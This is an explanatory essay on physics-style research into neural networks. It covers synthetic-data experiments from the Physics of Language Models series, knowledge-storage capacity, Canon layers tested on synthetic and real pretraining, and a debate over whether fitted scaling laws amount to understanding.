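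For deep learning, both sides lack much the same premise, a proof that the toy model and the real network belong to the same universality class. Someone who relies on shared features has to show that the two share the features that matter, and someone who relies on irrelevance has to show that the details the toy model omits are irrelevant.

The lattice gas shows why a resemblance is not enough. An early version on a square grid gave flows that depended on their direction relative to the grid, and a hexagonal grid removed the problem. Researchers had to work out that the shape of the grid mattered and the shape of the molecules did not.

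No such proof yet connects a toy model to a large language model. The activation classes describe untrained networks, and Peraza Coppola and colleagues' result describes networks close to the lazy regime. Similar representations show that networks have something in common, but Huh and colleagues point out that developers' shared preferences and hardware could also make models more alike.

Toy models also tend to simplify the data, which the exponents seem to depend on most. For example, Barkeshli and colleagues' random walks gave a parameter exponent two to three times that for web text. By physicists' standard, the two belong to different universality classes, so the random walks cannot explain the exponent for language.

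Without a proof, experimenters can test whether details are irrelevant by adding them to the toy model one at a time and measuring the exponent over a range of sizes. For example, they might add longer-range correlations in the text. If a detail is irrelevant, the exponents with and without it should get closer as the networks and datasets grow. If the gap stays the same or widens, the model should include that detail.

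## Controlled experiments on synthetic text: the Physics of Language Models papers

Testing whether a detail matters by adding it to a toy model requires control over the data, which researchers don't have with text from the web. In the series *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu of Meta, Yuanzhi Li of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and their co-authors get that control by generating the text themselves. They study a language model's abilities separately, such as handling grammar, storing facts and reasoning. For each ability, they write a program that produces unlimited text by known rules, then train a network from random weights on this text alone, a practice known as synthetic pretraining. They repeat the run with one feature of the text, network or training changed, and then look for signs of the rules in the network's internal values.

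If a model trained on web text correctly answers a question about Abraham Lincoln's birthplace, it may have learned the answer from a biography, or its training text may have included the same question and answer. When a model is trained from random weights on generated text, the experimenter knows which of these happened.

The method resembles an idealized physics experiment, such as Galileo's rolling of balls down smooth ramps. Friction and air resistance hide the pattern in most everyday motion, but on the ramps he found that distance grows as the square of the time. The papers in the series likewise report regularities from simplified conditions and seldom derive them. Physicists can correct Galileo's law for air resistance because they have a formula for it, but no such formula exists for what web text adds to generated text. The series aims to find "universal laws of all LLMs" (large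 language models), so its results must also hold without the simplifications.

### Biographies of invented people

In Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) studied when a network can use a fact it has memorized. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a random name, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. The sixth attribute, the city where the person works, is the city of the employer's headquarters. A program wrote six sentences about each person, one per attribute, choosing each from about 50 templates. A typical entry starts "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and refers to her as "she" from then on.

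The experiment had three stages:

1. **Pretraining.** A network of the GPT-2 design with 124 million parameters trained on all the biographies, passing over them 540 times. By the end, it predicted the first token of each attribute more than 99 per cent of the time.
2. **Fine-tuning.** The network trained on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?"
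3. **Testing.** It answered the same kinds of question about the other half. It had memorized their biographies but had trained on no questions about them.

The network correctly answered almost every question about the first half but 9.7 per cent of those about the second. A network with 682 million parameters, nearly 7,000 per person, also failed. Allen-Zhu and Li then changed only the biographies used in pretraining.

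| Biographies of each person | Accuracy on the second half |
|---|---|
| One, sentences in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five with different wording, standard order | 41% |
| Five with the same wording, random orders | 70% |
| Five with different wording, random orders | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes. A probe is a small classifier trained on the internal values of a network whose weights stay frozen. If the probe can predict a fact, those values contain the fact in an easily readable form. They placed probes just before each attribute in a biography and trained them to predict all six attributes. They kept the network frozen except for a small adjustment to its input layer.

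When each person had one biography in the standard order, the probe for the employer did no better than guessing until the token just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to 99.5 per cent. When each person had five reworded and shuffled biographies, the probe was 99.9 per cent accurate before the first attribute, when the network had processed little more than the person's name.

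A network can memorize a person's employer without linking it to the name, because the birth date and birth city together identify almost everyone in the data. There are 67,200 possible dates and 200 cities, which make 13.4 million combinations for 100,000 people, so fewer than one person in a hundred shares both with somebody else. In the standard order, the date and city come before the employer, so the network can use them instead of the name to predict it. A question that contains only the name leaves them out. Shuffling the sentences in several copies of each biography removes this shortcut, because the employer sometimes comes first. Using one random order per person does not remove it, since the same facts still precede the employer every time that person's biography appears. The birth date, which always came straight after the name in the standard order, was the only attribute on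 which the network did fairly well, at 33 per cent.

A second kind of probe supports this explanation. Allen-Zhu and Li gave the network only a person's name and trained a classifier to predict the person's attributes from the resulting hidden states. The classifier's accuracy closely tracked the network's accuracy on questions. They concluded that fine-tuning cannot make a fact retrievable if pretraining has not attached it to the name.

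The failure depends on the order of training. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions about the first half of the people into pretraining, the network correctly answered 86.6 per cent of the questions about the second half, even with one biography per person. It learned the answers for the first half early, then gradually connected them with the biographies.

Real text is also less uniform than the biographies, and much of it describes the same people in many ways. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, called celebrities, each with five varied biographies. They then fine-tuned the network only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent. Adding ordinary text from a collection of books instead did not help. A model trained on the web should therefore fail less often than the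 basic experiment suggests, if some of its training text describes similar facts in varied ways.

The pattern was the same for biographies written by Llama, Meta's language model, where accuracy on the less documented group rose from 10.0 to 76.3 per cent. Allen-Zhu and Li report that a later paper by Jiang and colleagues confirmed their results on a version of Llama pretrained on ordinary text. Allen-Zhu and Li advise developers to have a small model rewrite rare but important documents in several ways before pretraining.

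### Searching from the fact to the name

In the biographies the name comes first, and the probes find the attributes attached to it. This suggests that a network will do poorly at recovering a name from a birth date and employer. Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023) reports that networks could not do this inverse search, whatever the size of the network or dataset, and concludes that language models cannot serve as databases. Networks also did poorly at simple operations on stored facts, such as comparing two people's attributes.

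The paper also tested commercial models on individual examples of classification, comparison and inverse search, which GPT-4 and Llama-3 got wrong in May 2024. These examples show that the weakness existed outside the synthetic setting, but not how common it was. Those models are now more than two years old.

### Bits per parameter

Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) turns the biographies into a measurement of how much a network can store. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice, so picking one of 200 cities takes log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits. For all the independent attributes of one person, the total is

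$$\log_2(67{,}200\times200\times300\times100\times263) \approx 46.6 \text{ bits}$$

The factors are the numbers of birth dates, birth cities, universities, majors and employers. The city of work adds no information because the employer determines it. A random pronoun and the choice of name add a few bits per person. The largest set in the experiments, 20 million people, requires about a billion bits in total.

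Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks of many sizes on facts about different numbers of people. They used each network's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored, then divided that by its number of parameters. After enough training, the result was about 2 bits per parameter, regardless of the network's depth and width or the length and variety of the facts. At that rate, storing the facts about the 20 million people would take a network of about 500 million parameters.

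| Condition | Storage |
|---|---|
| Network trained on each fact 1,000 times | 2 bits per parameter |
| Network trained on each fact 100 times | 1 bit per parameter |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits after training | 2 bits per parameter |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits after training | 0.7 bits per parameter |
| 32 alternative sub-networks, using 8.8% of the parameters at a time | 1.3 times lower |
| Seven-eighths of the tokens useless, each fact seen 100 times | 20 times lower |

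This law does well on stability, one of the tests for phenomenological laws. The constant stayed the same across several architectures, even those without MLP layers, which do much of a network's non-linear processing. But nobody has derived the value of 2, and the law holds only when the training text is clean and repeats each fact many times. The last row matters most for real models, because their training data contains a lot of useless text. Useless text reduced capacity 20-fold when each fact appeared only 100 times, but by a factor of 1.3 when each appeared 1,000 times. In the 100-repetition case, putting a special marker in front of the useful text cut the loss to twofold, and the network learned what the marker meant without being told.

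Allen-Zhu and Li used the law to predict that a network with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they believe is more than the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. They did not measure how many bits of knowledge those 20.5 billion words contain.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates undisclosed parameter counts from the facts that models can recall, compares the estimate of 2 bits per parameter with two later ones of the same order. Morris and colleagues obtained about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models in 2025, after separating memorization from generalization. Lu and colleagues found in 2024 that the number of stored facts grows in proportion to model size, and estimated that memorizing all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data. The estimates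 of 2 and 3.6 need not agree exactly, since the first counts only facts about invented people. The difference affects any attempt to infer a model's size from its knowledge, because the same number of stored bits implies a network 1.8 times larger at 2 bits per parameter than at 3.6.

### Parse trees inside a network

Grammar is a different kind of test because a network cannot memorize all possible sentences. In Part 1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained networks on strings from context-free grammars, which are lists of rules for replacing one symbol with several. Their main grammars start from a single root symbol and apply the rules in six rounds, each time replacing every symbol with two or three others. The final strings contain only the symbols 1, 2 and 3 and are up to 729 symbols long. The network trains only on these strings, without the rules or the tree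 of replacements that produced them.

The strings are hard to parse because short pieces are ambiguous. In the hardest grammar, 9 can become 1 2 1 and 8 can become 1 2, so 1 2 1 could be one 9, or an 8 followed by the start of something else. The textbook solution is dynamic programming, which works out which symbols could have produced each short stretch, then combines these into longer stretches. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that this grammar allows more than 10⁸⁰ strings, a tiny fraction of the more than 10¹⁴⁰ possible strings of similar length.

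Networks of GPT-2's size learned to complete these strings correctly most of the time, and did much better when they encoded the distance between tokens instead of each token's absolute position. On the hardest grammar, the probabilities from the original GPT-2 design were about ten times as far from the true ones as those from the best variant. Even a network whose attention took fixed averages over preceding tokens beat the original design. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) say in the journal version of *Physics of Language Models*, Part 1, that this result led to their later work on architecture.

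They then trained probes to predict the symbols above each string position in the tree. The table gives the probes' accuracy for the hardest grammar.

| Level of the tree | GPT-2 with relative positions (rotary) | DeBERTa | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the string | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| Second | 98% | 100% | 50% |
| Third | 95% | 96% | 45% |
| Fourth | 93% | 84% | 59% |
| Just below the root | 94% | 78% | 69% |

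DeBERTa learns by filling in hidden tokens from the text on both sides. Nearby symbols are often enough to do this, which may explain why its internal values contain less information about the upper levels. In the GPT models, the information about a group of symbols is at the group's last token. Attention, the mechanism by which one token's representation draws on earlier ones, also tends to link the end of one group with the end of the neighbouring group, as dynamic programming would need to do to join them.

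Allen-Zhu and Li take this as evidence that GPT networks use something like dynamic programming. The evidence shows that the necessary information is present and that attention connects the right positions, but it does not identify the steps of the calculation. They acknowledge that the algorithm can be carried out in exponentially many ways, which makes it hard to tell which one a network follows.

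A grammar derived from real English sentences was so easy that networks with about 100,000 parameters learned it, so Allen-Zhu and Li designed harder ones. They chose a neatly layered family of grammars to get the cleanest results, and they do not claim that their findings cover all grammars. Words in natural language also have meanings, which help readers resolve ambiguities that must be resolved from structure alone in these grammars.

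### School mathematics with known solutions

Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces iGSM, a generator of school-level word problems. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Each manatee has 18 of one organ part, and each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that, or 21. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The problem also gives an irrelevant number of walruses in an estuary, and asks how many organs the salt marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so each manatee has 21 + 18 = 16 organs, and the answer is 21 × 16 = 14.

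The generator specifies which quantities depend on which, so a program can check every step of a solution. Ye and colleagues trained GPT-2 networks on problems with up to 15 operations. A 12-layer network solved 99 per cent of new 15-operation problems and 78 per cent of 23-operation problems. Memorizing solution patterns cannot explain these results, because Ye and colleagues kept the patterns of the test solutions out of the training data, and the 15-operation problems alone have at least 7 billion patterns.

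The solutions almost never contained an unnecessary step. To find out how the network avoided them, Ye and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each quantity would be needed. The probes were 99.8 per cent accurate on 15-operation problems before the network had written any of the solution, and 94.7 per cent accurate on 23-operation problems. In more than half of the cases where the network did write an unnecessary step, the probe had wrongly marked that quantity as needed, which links the probe's predictions to the network's later output. Ye and colleagues describe this as planning. They also found that the network's internal values contained dependencies between quantities that the question did not need.

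Network depth mattered more than size. In a harder series, where training problems had up to 21 operations, networks with 20 layers of width 576 solved 87 per cent of 32-operation problems, while networks with 4 layers of width 1,920 solved 27 per cent despite having about twice as many parameters. Probes at successive layers suggest that this is because deeper layers identify needed quantities farther from the question. Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws had suggested that a network's shape matters little, but such problems are a tiny part of web text, so the average loss could hide the effect of depth. Ye and colleagues add that writing out the planning steps would reduce the depth a network needs.

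### Mistakes followed by corrections

The most common error in these solutions is to start calculating a quantity before its inputs are known. For Part 2.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) deliberately added such errors to the training solutions, each followed immediately by a correction. Networks trained on this text were more accurate than those trained on the same number of tokens without errors. Within a reasonable range, adding more errors improved the results further, even when about half of the steps had one. The networks still wrote mostly correct steps and corrected the few errors they made.

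Ye and colleagues found that a network learned to correct its errors only if the pretraining text contained corrections or all its weights were later retrained on enough corrected examples. Adjusting a small number of parameters after pretraining taught it to detect its errors with more than 99 per cent accuracy, but not to correct them. In the biography study, too, a small adjustment after pretraining did not make up for what pretraining had left out.

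Perfect artificial errors are easy to make only because the generator has the correct solution. Ye and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which inserts a randomly chosen later step as the mistake and requires no understanding of the problem. It worked nearly as well on iGSM. They do not claim that their data would directly help build commercial models.

### The 2026 check on the generator

Puduppully and colleagues retrained a 124-million-parameter network on iGSM and checked its steps as well as its answers. At 15 operations, 0.5 per cent of correct answers came with an invalid solution, compared with 31.6 per cent at 23 operations. About half of those invalid solutions at 23 operations looked sound on their own, with correct arithmetic, and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities. Their network solved 58 per cent of problems at 23 operations, fewer than the original network.

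Some of this comes from the generator's arithmetic. There are only 23 possible answers, and any product with a zero factor is zero, so always answering zero is right about 15 per cent of the time. A wrong step can therefore lead to the right answer more easily than in ordinary arithmetic.

They also trained networks on damaged solutions. When they replaced each solution with one from another problem, the network still answered 82 per cent of problems of up to 15 operations, but a network trained with no solution steps answered 88 per cent. Shuffled solutions did help. With the first 30 per cent of each solution's sentences jumbled, the network solved 75 per cent of 15-operation problems, against 25 per cent without any steps, even though none of the solutions it wrote was valid.

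Puduppully and colleagues also tested planning. Every iGSM training problem asks for the last quantity in the chain of dependencies, so a network that always calculates towards the end of the chain would appear to select what the question needs. When they trained a network on solutions that calculated every quantity, only 40 per cent of its 15-operation solutions were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9 per cent for the usual training. They then kept each problem's text but asked about a different quantity. In an enlarged version of the problems, with many more statements to ignore, this raised the share of correct solutions with unnecessary steps from 1.3 to 9.6 per cent. Between 89 and 97 per cent of the extra quantities lay on the path to the original question.

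This shows that short solutions depend partly on how the generator poses its questions, so they are weaker evidence of planning than Ye and colleagues supposed. It does not show that the network ignores the question, since more than 90 per cent of the correct solutions to the altered problems still had no unnecessary steps. Puduppully and colleagues did not repeat the probe experiments. On altered questions, Ye and colleagues' probes still identified the needed quantities with 93 to 96 per cent accuracy in the easier series and 90 to 92 per cent in the harder one.

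## From synthetic tasks to real pretraining: Canon layers and the question of transfer

The synthetic results in *Physics of Language Models* matter for working models only if they carry over to networks trained on ordinary text. Allen-Zhu tested this with a new component, the Canon layer. He developed it on synthetic tasks in Part 4.1 of the series (2025), mostly using networks with fewer than 100 million parameters. In Part 4.2 (2026), he added it to networks with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters trained on web text.

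### Noise at academic scale

University researchers often compare network designs by training models of about 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Allen-Zhu trained the same Transformer eight times at this scale, changing the random seed each time. Its score varied by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, and by 9 points on a test of extracting facts from documents. The variation remained large when he kept the data order fixed and changed only the starting weights. The scores of the designs he compared typically differed by only 1 or 2 points.

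Models at this scale also lack some skills entirely. Allen-Zhu gave models the birth years of three people, told them that three others were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. The models scored 30 to 36 per cent, about the 33 per cent expected from guessing among the three years, so the test can't rank designs. He doesn't trust training loss as a substitute, because some designs lower it quickly by memorizing but remain poor at complex reasoning.

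### Five tasks

Allen-Zhu therefore wrote five synthetic tasks, each meant to isolate one skill, and trained separate networks on each.

| Task | What the network must do | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Depo | Read the links of a closed loop of points in random order, then name the point k steps after a given one | Reasoning depth |
| Brevo | Read a graph of dependencies, then list everything a given point depends on in a valid order | Reasoning breadth |
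| Capo | Recall facts about invented people after 100 readings of each biography | Knowledge capacity |
| Mano | Work out an arithmetic expression modulo 23 | Using stored knowledge |
| Lano | Generate valid strings from a context-free grammar | Hierarchical structure |

In Mano, for example, the network might have to compute 13 × 20 + (15 − 2), which is 273, or 20 modulo 23. It must answer without writing down intermediate steps. Allen-Zhu requires this because a model that can reason four steps internally can cover 32 steps by writing out eight such stages, but only the four internal steps reflect its architecture.

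He ran most tasks at three difficulty levels and four network sizes, with 8 or 12 layers of width 512 or 768, and kept the best result from several learning rates. He trained every network for the same number of steps, so a low score means that a design learns a skill slowly, and the design might still succeed with more training.

### A weighted sum over neighbouring tokens

Suppose a text contains A followed by B, and later A again. A good model should predict B. Attention from the second A to the first does not provide this answer, because the representation of the first A contains nothing about B, which comes after it. A Transformer typically solves this with two layers. The first copies information about A into the representation of the neighbouring B, and the second uses that information to attend from the later A to B.

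A Canon layer does the copying without attention. It adds to each token's representation a weighted sum over that token and the three before it:

$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{j=0}^{3} w_j\odot h_{t-j}$$

h_t is the list of numbers that represents token t, the w are lists of trained weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Canon layers are named after the musical canon, where a melody repeats after a fixed delay. At width 2,048, a Canon layer has 8,192 weights, while a full weight matrix has about 4.2 million.

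Allen-Zhu inserts these layers at four points in each Transformer block: before attention, inside attention, before the MLP and inside the MLP. Together they add about 0.15 per cent to the parameters of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. His first implementation slowed training by about 13 per cent, and a later one by 2 to 3 per cent. Similar short convolutions already existed inside Mamba and in a Transformer variant called Primer. He added the other insertion points and the separate h_t term, without which training was slower and less stable.

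### Gains on the synthetic tasks

In the easier version of Depo, Allen-Zhu trained networks on questions of up to eight steps. A standard Transformer scored close to zero on four-step questions, while one with Canon layers scored above 50 per cent on eight-step questions. In the harder version, each point's name was five to seven tokens long and questions had up to 16 steps. The standard Transformer failed completely, while the one with Canon layers was highly accurate on 16-step questions.

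The other gains were smaller. On the largest Brevo graphs with one-token names, Canon layers raised accuracy from 12 to 26 per cent in the smallest network and from 53 to 65 per cent in the largest. Knowledge capacity rose by 10 to 15 per cent, and the networks could handle arithmetic expressions about 30 per cent longer.

Saving one attention layer cannot explain a two- to fourfold gain in depth. Canon layers in the first block alone produced only a small part of that gain, and in some runs the network learned one-step questions at the same speed with or without them. Allen-Zhu proposes that a network learns one step, then two, then three, and that each new step requires changes to features in lower layers and at earlier tokens. Canon layers give these corrections a short route back to earlier tokens, though the experiments do not trace the corrections through the network. He adds that a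 standard Transformer could eventually reach similar accuracy with unlimited training.

Canon layers also made up for missing information about position. Most modern Transformers use rotary position encoding, which rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on the token's position. Without any position encoding, a Transformer scored close to zero on the synthetic tasks. With Canon layers, it matched a rotary Transformer that also had Canon layers, except on the grammar task. Rotating only a quarter of the dimensions worked better than rotating all or none of them.

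### Linear-attention models

A Transformer keeps a record of every earlier token, so the cost of each new token grows with the length of the text. Linear-attention models compress everything they have read into a matrix S of fixed size. Gated linear attention (GLA) has the simplest rule:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}$$

The factor α shrinks the old contents, and the last term stores a value v under a key k. Gated DeltaNet (GDN) first reads what the matrix already holds for that key, called r here, and writes only a correction, whose strength β lies between 0 and 1:

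$$r_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}k_t, \qquad S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - r_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

Mamba2 uses a different and more elaborate update, and also contains a short convolution.

On the synthetic tasks, Canon layers raised GLA's reasoning depth from one step to four, and GLA then matched or outperformed Mamba2. When Allen-Zhu removed Mamba2's built-in convolution, its performance fell to GLA's level. GDN gained the least from Canon layers. He concluded that much of what Mamba2 and GDN add may only mix neighbouring tokens.

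He then gave every design Canon layers and compared them again. The linear models stored about 40 per cent more knowledge per parameter, but Transformers reasoned over eight steps to the linear models' four on the easier Depo task, and 16 to four on the harder one. Allen-Zhu blames errors in storing and retrieving information, which build up over several steps. If each step succeeded 95 per cent of the time, for example, a chain of 16 would succeed only 44 per cent of the time. Lack of memory is not the cause, because the harder task with 75 points requires fewer than 1,700 bits and the 12-layer Mamba2 model had about 1.2 million numbers in its memory.

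### The first runs on real text

Part 4.1 also tests Canon layers in real pretraining, with 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens of web text. Some of the synthetic effects carried over. Canon layers raised GLA to the level of GDN, and the Transformer without position encoding to the level of the rotary one. But adding them to a standard rotary Transformer made no clear difference. Given the noise the paper describes, this result is not evidence for or against the layers.

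NeurIPS reviewers assessed an early version of Part 4.1. According to the published abstract, that version did not include the synthetic experiments on GDN or the larger runs of Part 4.2.

### Trillion-token runs

For Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch on one or two trillion tokens of filtered and partly rewritten web text. An 8-billion-parameter run cost about $100,000. The table compares Transformers with and without Canon layers. Each score is the better of the results from two learning rates. The last column gives the share of training tokens the Canon model saved in reaching the standard model's final score on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions.

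| Parameters | Tokens | Average of 13 benchmarks | MMLU | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 1 trillion | 57.7 → 58.9 | 44.5 → 47.0 | 25% |
| 1.3 billion | 2 trillion | 57.7 → 58.7 | 45.5 → 46.8 | 37% |
| 3 billion | 1 trillion | 62.3 → 63.8 | 53.2 → 56.1 | 32% |
| 8 billion | 1 trillion | 66.9 → 67.7 | 60.6 → 62.4 | 28% |

In every row, the worse of the two Canon runs beat the better of the two standard runs on the 13-benchmark average. If the layers made no difference and all the runs were independent, this would happen about one time in 1,300. The runs were not fully independent, since they shared a random seed and much of their data, and Allen-Zhu did not measure how much scores vary between seeds at this scale. The agreement across model sizes is still good evidence of a real gain, but the size of the gain is less certain. Moving the target score by one point can put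 the saving anywhere from 21 to 46 per cent at 1.3 billion parameters and one trillion tokens, and from 27 to 34 per cent at 8 billion parameters.

The Canon Transformers also applied rotary encoding to only a quarter of the dimensions, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. The linear models have no explicit position encoding, so they help isolate the effect of Canon layers. Adding these layers raised the benchmark average of GLA5, an improved version of GLA, by 2.8 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 1.2 at 3 billion and 0.4 at 8 billion. Canon layers can therefore help on their own, but in GLA5 the gain shrinks as the model grows. The Transformers' token saving has no such trend over the same sizes.

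### Which predictions held

The ranking of linear models mostly carried over from synthetic tasks to real pretraining. Without Canon layers, GDN2, a similarly improved GDN, led GLA5 by 0.4 to 1.1 points on the benchmark average. With Canon layers, the two were within 0.3 points at every size, and their training losses were nearly identical. GDN2 still led by about a point on MMLU at 3 and 8 billion parameters, so its correction rule may do more than mix neighbouring tokens.

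Part 4.1's prediction that adding Canon layers never hurts a linear model failed at 1.3 billion parameters, where the layers lowered Mamba2's MMLU score from 45.4 to 43.1. Allen-Zhu calls this a genuine regression because the gap lasted through the second half of training.

The synthetic tasks also pointed to a weakness in linear models that does not show up in standard benchmarks. Allen-Zhu gave each model five people's birth years, spread through unrelated Wikipedia text, and asked for one of them. Every model scored at least 99 per cent without the Wikipedia text. With 500 tokens of added text, Transformers still scored at least 99.5 per cent, while linear models scored between 72 and 98 per cent. With 2,000 tokens, no linear model exceeded 73.3 per cent. Yet GLA5 and GDN2 with Canon layers beat the Transformers on the benchmark average at every size. Waleffe and colleagues had earlier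 found a similar weakness in an 8-billion-parameter Mamba2 model asked to look up phone-book entries, which independently supports the prediction.

The largest synthetic result, the gain in reasoning depth, has not yet appeared in the real runs. On the birth-year question that requires two steps, nearly every model still guessed after a trillion tokens. The 8-billion-parameter Transformers reached about 50 per cent, but most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of other text were added. The two- to fourfold gain on synthetic tasks shrank to about one point on benchmarks that mostly test knowledge and common sense. Nobody yet knows whether the reasoning gain carries over to real pretraining.

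### Reproduction and adoption

The evidence for Canon layers in both papers comes from Allen-Zhu's own experiments. He has published the code, the training recipes and the weights of the 16 Transformers, but not the weights of the linear models. At the price per GPU-hour implied by his figures, repeating one comparison at 1.3 billion parameters would cost about $35,000, which a well-funded university group could afford.

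Allen-Zhu reports that two much larger models released in 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling (975 billion parameters) and Marin (535 billion), include short convolutions. Both place them inside attention, as Primer did, and on the outputs of the attention and MLP layers. This shows that other developers find local mixing worthwhile, but it does not test his recipe.

### Predicting future models

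Allen-Zhu began Part 4.2 by treating real pretraining as the standard for judging the synthetic tasks, but by the end he came close to treating the synthetic tasks as the standard. Web text contains few clear examples of multi-step reasoning, so current models barely learn it and benchmarks can't rank designs by it. If future developers add such examples through better data or reinforcement learning, a synthetic task that supplies them from the start may predict which designs will do well, at a hundredth to a thousandth of the cost of a real run. He also advises developers to put reasoning examples into pretraining early.

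This argument is hard to test because almost any result can be made to fit it. If a real run agrees with the synthetic ranking, it confirms the prediction. If it shows no difference, a defender can say that the run was too small or its data too poor. Allen-Zhu gave that explanation when Canon layers made no clear difference at 100 billion tokens, and the larger runs supported it. He gives the same explanation for multi-step reasoning, but no larger run has yet settled that question.

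He published the gain for Transformers on synthetic tasks in May 2025 and released the larger Transformers that July. But he added GDN to the synthetic tasks only after the conference version, so the publication dates don't show whether he predicted the match between GLA and GDN before seeing it in large models. He also says that the improved output gates in GLA5 and GDN2 first worked well on synthetic tasks, but he has not published those runs.

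His advice to developers suggests a test that the synthetic tasks could fail. An experimenter could state the model size, the share of multi-step questions and the expected ranking in advance, then train matched models on web text mixed with that share of questions. Based on the synthetic results, Transformers with Canon layers should learn longer chains than standard Transformers on the same training budget, and linear models should lag behind both. If the standard Transformers did as well as the Canon versions, the synthetic tasks would have given the wrong ranking for the kind of data they are meant to predict results on.

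## The objection that curve-fitting is mistaken for understanding

A developer could use Allen-Zhu's synthetic tasks to choose a network design without knowing why the design works. Critics think much of the physics-style programme is in this position, with formulas that forecast well and no account of what lies behind them. Nobody on record holds the whole objection, but its parts fit together into one argument:

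1. A fitted formula tells people what happens but not why.
2. Several different mechanisms can produce the same curve.
3. The programme mostly derives facts that people already knew.
4. Trial and error could have found its useful results.
5. The programme therefore does not yet supply understanding.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes what from why, and holds that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for deep scientific understanding. A neural network that correctly predicts an experiment's result may have found a causal structure, a stable correlation that nobody can explain, or an accident of its training data. The same is true of a formula that a person fits. Kaplan and colleagues' points lay almost exactly on a line with an allocation exponent of 0.73, but much of that value came from how they counted parameters.

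Even defenders of the programme accept that several mechanisms fit the same curve. Simon and colleagues list several possible explanations of scaling laws without settling on one.

The complaints about retrodiction and trial and error come from LawrenceC, a contributor to the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety. In *Quick Paper Review*, his April 2026 review of the paper by Simon and colleagues, he says that such theory has mainly been used so far to produce more theory that retrodicts known phenomena. He makes an exception for hyperparameter rules such as μP, but says people could have found these by experiment or with toy models. Engineers told him that academic theories of this kind had not helped them with large language models.

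Ziming Liu supports the programme but thinks the wider field has skipped understanding. He argues that physicists want to change the world by understanding it, so they tolerate insights that have no use yet. AI researchers, in his view, want to change the world directly, and scaling laws let them do so without understanding. He calls this missing understanding a "cognitive debt" that the field will have to repay. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the same incentive. Better performance used to require better algorithms, which took expertise and understanding to design. Methods that scale well often keep improving with more data and compute, so there is less need to explain them.

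### Learning mechanics

In April 2026, Simon and 13 co-authors argued, with five lines of evidence, that a theory of neural networks is emerging. They say it resembles the branches of physics called mechanics because it describes how weights move under the influence of gradients. *Learning Mechanics*, an announcement from Imbue, the AI company where Simon works, begins by noting that anyone can write down a network's architecture, data, objective and learning rule, yet the field trains networks largely by "intuition, folklore, trial and error".

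| Line of evidence | Example in deep learning | Counterpart in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable settings | Deep linear networks | The hydrogen atom |
| Simplifying limits | Infinite width | A gas with infinitely many molecules |
| Simple empirical laws | Scaling laws, the edge of stability | The laws of Kepler and Boyle |
| Separable hyperparameters | μP | The Reynolds number, which indicates whether flow in a pipe is smooth or turbulent |
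| Universal phenomena | Similar representations in different networks | Critical points |

They also set seven requirements for the finished theory. It should be fundamental, so that any assumption about weights or performance eventually follows from the description of training. It should be mathematical, and predictive enough for simple, repeatable experiments to check. It should be comprehensive, covering training, hidden representations and final weights in a single account, though not in every detail. It should also be intuitive, useful to engineers and people who work on safety, and "humble", meaning explicit about where it stops working.

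No current result meets all seven criteria. Central flows are mathematical and predictive and have a stated range, but they take the rise in sharpness as given. Scaling laws are useful and predictive, but nobody can derive their constants. μP comes from first principles and engineers use it, but it covers only hyperparameters.

Some critics complain that decades of work have produced no theory. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's practical success is recent, that researchers now have working systems to measure, and that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. They accept that a theory of a whole language model is a long way off, but they point to "local theories", which explain one part of the system and are useful on their own. Their examples are scaling laws, rules for hyperparameters, optimizers motivated by theory, and methods that use the neural tangent kernel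 to trace a model's output back to particular training examples.

Scaling laws are the most widely used of these examples, but they are the fitted curves that the objection is about. The optimizers are weaker support than they look, because the same paper says it is still unclear why some optimizers work better than others. The hyperparameter rules are the strongest example, because theorists derived them and engineers then tested them.

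LawrenceC thinks *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* makes a better case that some theory will exist than that it will be broad or useful. As he reads it, learning mechanics isn't meant to explain all of deep learning, so it could achieve its aims and still fall short of the paper's title.

### What understanding requires

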